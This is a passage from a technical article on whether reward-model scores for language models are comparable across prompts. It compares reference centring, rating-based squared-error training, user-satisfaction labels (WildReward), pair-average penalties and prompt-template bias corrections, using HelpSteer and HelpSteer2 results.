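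Much of the variation between prompts comes from the text of the responses. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the share on HelpSteer2 was still 0.44 to 0.59. Responses to the same question tend to share a topic, format and length, and these features affect a reward model's scores even when the question is removed. But without the real prompts, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings across the HelpSteer prompts fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the offset that tracks human ratings therefore seems to come from scoring the response together with its prompt.

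*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates an offset unrelated to quality by changing only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and scoring the same response after both versions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave systematically higher scores when the prompt said white or male. This model also lost the most from centring on HelpSteer, so a model's offsets can be useful overall and still contain a clear bias.

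### Moving a threshold to new prompts

On a common scale, a cut-off score would mean the same thing for any set of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a cut-off for each of six reward models that kept 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, these cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the models and about 32 percent for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

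HelpSteer2 may simply contain more good responses. The responses above the cut-offs had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as those kept from HelpSteer. But the share of them rated below 2 rose for every model, from 0.4–3.1 percent in HelpSteer to 3.4–8.5 percent in HelpSteer2, which suggests that the cut-offs had become more lenient. We can't tell from these ratings how much the standard changed, because different people rated the two data sets under different procedures. If all six models measured quality on a common scale, cut-offs that were equally strict on HelpSteer should also pass roughly similar shares of HelpSteer2. But one model's cut-off passed 32 percent and another's passed 60 percent.

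Comparing language models by their average reward can go wrong in the same way when the models answer different prompts. The researchers ranked five language models in 20 trials, giving each model a particular mix of prompts, such as only the longer ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B always ranked them in the same order as when all five answered every prompt. Each of the other five core reward models produced a different order in 7 to 12 of the 20 trials. Reference centring didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a large language model used as a judge.

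It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. The researchers filtered the same pool once by raw scores and once by centred scores, then trained a small language model on each selection. The two selections were quite different, but judges did not prefer either resulting model over the other. Both won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model, so the training had too little effect to show which filter was better.

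## How can a common scale be built in during training?

Same-prompt labels don't determine each prompt's average score, so a developer who wants that average to be meaningful has to add information. Annotators can provide it by comparing answers to different prompts, putting a price on improvements, or rating responses one at a time. Users provide some through their reactions. The developer can also make an assumption about the averages, for example that the scores of the two responses in every training pair average zero. The meaning of equal scores on different prompts depends on which of these methods the developer chooses.

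### Ratings and squared error

Suppose people rate each response from 0 to 4 against one written standard. Training then usually minimises the squared difference between the score r and the rating h. For a group of responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (r − h)² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here e is the error r − h for a single response, and a bar marks an average over the group. If people rate two responses 4 and 2 and the model scores them 3 and 2, the errors are −1 and 0. The average squared error is 0.5, and each part contributes 0.25. Adding 0.5 to both scores reduces the second part to zero but changes neither the first part nor the Bradley-Terry loss. The first part also fixes the unit, because it is zero only when a gap of two rating points produces a gap of two reward points on every prompt.

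Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test how much the prompt averages matter. They trained reward models from the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter sizes of the language model Qwen3 on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version used the full squared error. In another, they shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, so training pulled each prompt's scores towards some other prompt's average. A third left out the second part of the loss. They trained every version with five random seeds and used each model to select the top 30 percent of 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts.

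| Prompt averages in training | Average rating of responses kept, 0.6B | Same, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B | Same, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 3.35 | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | 3.23 | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| Left out | 3.20 | 3.23 | 74.2% | 76.1% |

Training with correct averages beat both alternatives by 0.10 to 0.12 points, at both model sizes and with every seed. Random selection would give 2.85, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.81. At 1.7B, correct averages raised the share of this possible improvement that was achieved from 39 to 52 percent. But the models trained without averages had the highest within-prompt accuracy, so a developer who picked a reward model by its benchmark score would have picked a worse one for this filter.

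The shuffled version also shows what to expect from centring. A network can't predict a shuffled average from the prompt unless it memorises it, so the best it can do is aim for the same overall average on every prompt. The shuffled version did no better than training without the averages.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and selected responses from the 378-prompt HelpSteer pool. At 1.7B, the selected responses had a mean rating of 3.22 with correct averages, 3.16 without averages, 3.14 with shuffled averages and 3.04 with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Training without the averages therefore gave two-thirds of the advantage over Bradley-Terry, probably because it used the sizes of the rating gaps instead of only the winners.

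Averages helped here even though the HelpSteer2 ratings show almost no consistent difference between prompts. A pair's average rating also depends on how good its two responses are. If one pair is rated 4 and 3 and another is rated 1 and 0, the gap is the same in both, so the averages are needed to tell that both responses in the first pair are better than both in the second.

Nobody has shown that this better selection produces a better language model.

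### Do ratings make the ranking worse?

Training on ratings doesn't have to reduce within-prompt accuracy much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares rating-based training with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses, using a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 percent, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7 percent. The paper recommends rating-trained models for filtering with a fixed threshold, and says Bradley-Terry scores should be compared only with other scores for the same prompt.

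Its best model, at 94.1 percent, was trained first on ratings and then on preference pairs. The second stage did not preserve the 0-to-4 rating scale, and the model's final scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The researchers also extrapolated the weights past the end of training, which may have widened that range. A developer who wants both an accurate ranking and a common scale would probably have to keep using the rating loss during pair training.

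Ratings can also be used to adjust a finished reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted each rating with the formula

predicted rating = a + b₁ × (r − μ) + b₂ × μ

where μ is the average score of the reference responses to the prompt. If prompt averages were mostly noise, the best b₂ would be close to zero. They fitted the formula on half of the HelpSteer pool and used it to select from the other half. Across the six core models, the average rating of the selected responses changed by between −0.01 and +0.02, which is no clear improvement. The formula can change how much all the averages count, but it can't identify the prompts whose averages are wrong.

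### Learning from the user's next message

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward without hiring raters. They took real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and used each user's next message as evidence about the previous answer. The language model gpt-oss-120b sorted these messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

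In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 percent were neutral (they did not judge the response), 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. The researchers relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted well to a nearby answer on a similar subject. They discarded the remaining neutral cases and kept 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

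Their network estimates three probabilities for each response, namely that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The ordinal loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions:

loss = −Σₖ log(probability given to the right answer about whether the label is above k)

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the label is 3, the right answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9 = 0.72. The levels are the same for every prompt, so shifting all the probabilities for one prompt changes the loss, as it does with ratings. The loss uses only the order of the four levels. In the score, however, each step between neighbouring levels adds one point, so the step from rejection to correction counts as much as the step from engagement to thanks.

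To test comparisons across prompts, Peng and colleagues took new conversations and roughly balanced the positive and negative cases. Two of them then removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal taste, which left 948 responses for the ROC test. WildReward separated good from bad responses better than the reward models trained on preference pairs. But it had an advantage, because the test labels came from the same sorting procedure as its training labels.

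That advantage disappeared on the HelpSteer pool, where annotators had rated the responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the responses WildReward-8B selected averaged 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six core models. Satisfied users and helpfulness raters may want different things, so a developer can't assume a scale learned from one group will suit the other.

### Does satisfaction measure quality?

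Satisfaction depends partly on how hard the request is. Someone who asks for 17 + 25 nearly always gets what they need, while someone who asks for a proof of a hard theorem often doesn't. A scale based on satisfaction therefore suits a service that needs acceptable answers, but not a developer looking for unusually good attempts at hard problems.

Some influences on satisfaction have little to do with quality under either definition. One is how easily users can discover mistakes. A programmer discovers a bug by running the code, but a parent may never find out that a medicine dose was wrong. Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, 0.3 percent of the data. The correction raised the smaller WildReward model's accuracy from 28.5 to 90.4 percent on benchmark questions where refusing was right,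 but lowered it from 97.0 to 72.0 percent on harmless questions, where answering was right.

Leaving out users who give no feedback can also distort the labels. Suppose 100 users ask for sums and 95 get a correct answer. Two of those 95 say thanks, and four of the other five complain. Another 100 users ask for proofs and 20 get a good one. Ten of those 20 say thanks, and 20 of the other 80 complain. If we drop the users who said nothing, two-thirds of the labels are negative for both sums (4 of 6) and proofs (20 of 30). A reward model trained on these labels would score the two kinds of answer about equally, even though far more of the sums were right.

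The labels also mix users' opinions with gpt-oss-120b's own judgments, because the instructions allowed the model to judge the quality of the answer when a message was unclear.

Collecting feedback from more users helps average out individual standards. With the same amount of data, models trained on feedback from ten times as many users did better on a benchmark of same-prompt comparisons. But averaging can't remove a tendency shared by most people who ask a certain kind of question.

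### Making every pair average zero

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed to align scores for another reason. They combined five reward models into an ensemble, so that some models could make up for the errors of others. Cautious ways to combine the scores include taking the median or the minimum. If one model's offset for a prompt is 10 points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always be that model's score, however good or bad the response is. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

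η × (r(x, chosen response) + r(x, rejected response))²

The weight η can be small because shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change how well they fit the preference labels. The penalty makes different models' scores for the same prompt comparable. Any shared convention for the zero point would do this, so zero doesn't have to correspond to a particular level of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses don't need the penalty.

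The earlier linear model, with weights for accuracy, length and arithmetic prompts, shows how the penalty affects comparisons between prompts. Suppose the model has learned to give one point per 100 words, essays average 420 words, and answers to sums average 20. If both are equally accurate, answers to sums score about 4 points less than essays. Preference labels don't affect the weight for arithmetic prompts, but the penalty pushes it up to about 4 and subtracts about 4.2 from every score, so both kinds of answer average zero. This improves comparisons if the two kinds of answer are equally good on average, but if the answers to sums are better, it hides the difference.

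### Using centred scores to label more data

Xu and colleagues use almost the same penalty in *PerSPL*, their method for training reward models for individual users. They square the average of the pair's two scores instead of their sum, which makes the penalty a quarter as large, and give it a weight of 0.01.

In their main experiments, each user in the initial training supplied between 25 and 150 comparisons, while the shared pools held between 3,000 and 150,000 responses without labels. After a first round of training on comparisons, *PerSPL* fits each user's curve by giving preferred responses a target of 1 and rejected ones a target of 0. If δ is the score at which the curve reaches one half, the loss for an unlabelled response with score r is

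−log σ(r − δ) if the curve labels it good, and −log σ(δ − r) if the curve labels it bad

The method then retrains the model from scratch on the comparisons and the new labels together, updates the labels and repeats.

Xu and colleagues switched centring and the extra labels on and off to separate their effects. The table shows within-prompt accuracy for users who took part in the initial training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, and the Reddit users are real people who compared summaries.

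| Training | HelpSteer2, similar users | HelpSteer2, more varied users | Reddit, 100 comparisons each | Reddit, 150 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 70.9% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| With centring | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| With extra labels | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| With both | 71.6% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Centring alone had almost no effect on accuracy, as expected, since the test only compares responses to the same prompt. The extra labels reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. The gains for users who joined later were smaller, from 0.0 to 0.6 points, and only one of the four was clearly above zero.

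The direct evidence for the explanation that centring makes the extra labels more accurate is mixed. On HelpSteer2, centring raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of candidate labels by 2.2 points. On Reddit, it changed a similar measure by −1.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.7, even though the extra labels helped most there.

The penalty can also be too strong. At a weight of 0.01, the loss on new same-prompt pairs fell slightly, but at a weight of 1 it rose by about 0.07 on both data sets. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed features, a small penalty can improve accuracy at labelling single responses with little increase in the loss on pairs. Except in a special case, accuracy rises in proportion to the penalty's weight, while the loss rises only in proportion to the square of the weight.

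On all four data sets, *PerSPL* had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods compared. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it reached 82.0 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for the next best method. Its advantage depends on which models wrote the unlabelled responses. In a test with deliberately noisy preference labels, the unlabelled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 when they all came from other models.

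### An offset that belongs to a format

A reward model can also learn an offset for a style of response. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that ask for a certain format, such as a technical article or an advertisement. If every training response to a prompt follows the requested format, the labels include no comparison between a technical article and an advertisement. The reward model may then add points for the technical format itself.

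Unlike a prompt offset, this offset doesn't always cancel in reinforcement learning, because a language model in training can write an article when the user asked for an advertisement. In the paper's example, a user wants an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article higher than an advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15), even though the article was in the wrong format.

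Wang and colleagues add a second output, C(x), that predicts a prompt's average score from the prompt alone. They add a penalty to the loss and subtract C(x) from each score before reinforcement learning:

penalty = η × [(r(x, chosen response) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected response) − C(x))²]

If m is the average of the two scores and d is the gap between them, the bracket equals 2(m − C(x))² + d²/2. So this penalty also shrinks the gap, unlike the penalties of Eisenstein and colleagues and of *PerSPL*.

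After training with the penalty, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. This reversal must have come from the penalty's effect on the network's weights during training, because subtracting C(x) lowers every response to the prompt by the same amount and so can't change their order. The subtraction can still make reinforcement learning less noisy.

This correction alone had mixed results. On a reward model benchmark, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 74.0 percent for everyday chat but rose from 52.2 to 55.4 percent for reasoning. The language model trained with the corrected rewards scored 2.98 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 3.09 for ordinary training. Adding a correction for response length raised the score to 3.67. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their added constraints make the reward model less accurate.

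They also assume that different kinds of prompt should have similar average scores once the bias is gone. Their charts show the averages for different formats moving closer together, but the method is designed to produce that result. If the available responses included excellent advertisements and poor technical articles, the averages ought to differ.

### Why centring helps in one case and hurts in another

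Centring made *PerSPL*'s extra labels useful, yet reference centring lowered the quality of the responses that all six core models selected from HelpSteer. These results are consistent because the methods have different goals. *PerSPL* has to determine whether a response is better than the alternatives for its own prompt. One response in each training pair wins and the other loses, even if both are excellent or both are terrible, so the average quality of a prompt's responses does not affect the label. The HelpSteer filter has to find the responses with the highest ratings, so it matters that some prompts have better responses than others.

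For example, a reward model might correctly predict ratings of 4 and 3 for two responses to prompt A, and ratings of 2 and 1 for two responses to prompt B. A filter then keeps two of the four responses.

| Scores | Responses kept | Kept responses that beat their alternative | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | A1 and A2 | 1 of 2 | 3.5 |
| Centred | A1 and B1 | 2 of 2 | 3.0 |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7B model to predict 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, which resembles centring because every pair has an average target of one half. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it identified the preferred response 75.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the models trained on ratings or with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the responses it selected from HelpSteer had an average rating of 3.05, compared with 3.22 for the model trained on ratings. Part of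 this gap came from less accurate ranking within prompts (62.9 against 68.1 percent on HelpSteer) rather than from prompt averages.

Errors in the offsets can still be larger than the real differences between prompts. If a reward model scored proofs 5 points too low and their true disadvantage was 1 point, centring would leave an error of 1 point instead of 5. A developer needs some ratings to know whether the errors or the real differences are larger.

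### What the labels cost

| Method | Extra labels | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | Ratings of single responses | Standards that raters apply differently to different kinds of prompt |
| Ordinal loss on user satisfaction | None from annotators, but many real conversations | Mistakes users can't see, and differences in who replies |
| Zero average for every pair | None | Real differences in average quality, and differences in the unit between prompts |
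| Subtracting a predicted prompt average | None | Real differences in average quality, and points for a format the user didn't request |

Ratings are the most expensive of these. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators usually judged each pair, and they rated both responses on five qualities before choosing between them. Ratings also miss fine distinctions. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases. Pairwise comparisons are therefore useful for ranking responses to the same prompt, even if a developer uses ratings for the averages.

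Ratings are costly, but a single rating per response can be enough to improve selection. The experiment with 5,239 prompts used about 21,000 ratings, each from one person. Estimating an offset between two broad kinds of prompt takes far fewer ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 ratings of sums and 100 of proofs, each for a different prompt, estimate the average difference in quality with a standard error of about 0.14 points. The developer could compare this estimate with the difference in average reward, but would still not know which individual sums or proofs the reward model scores too high.
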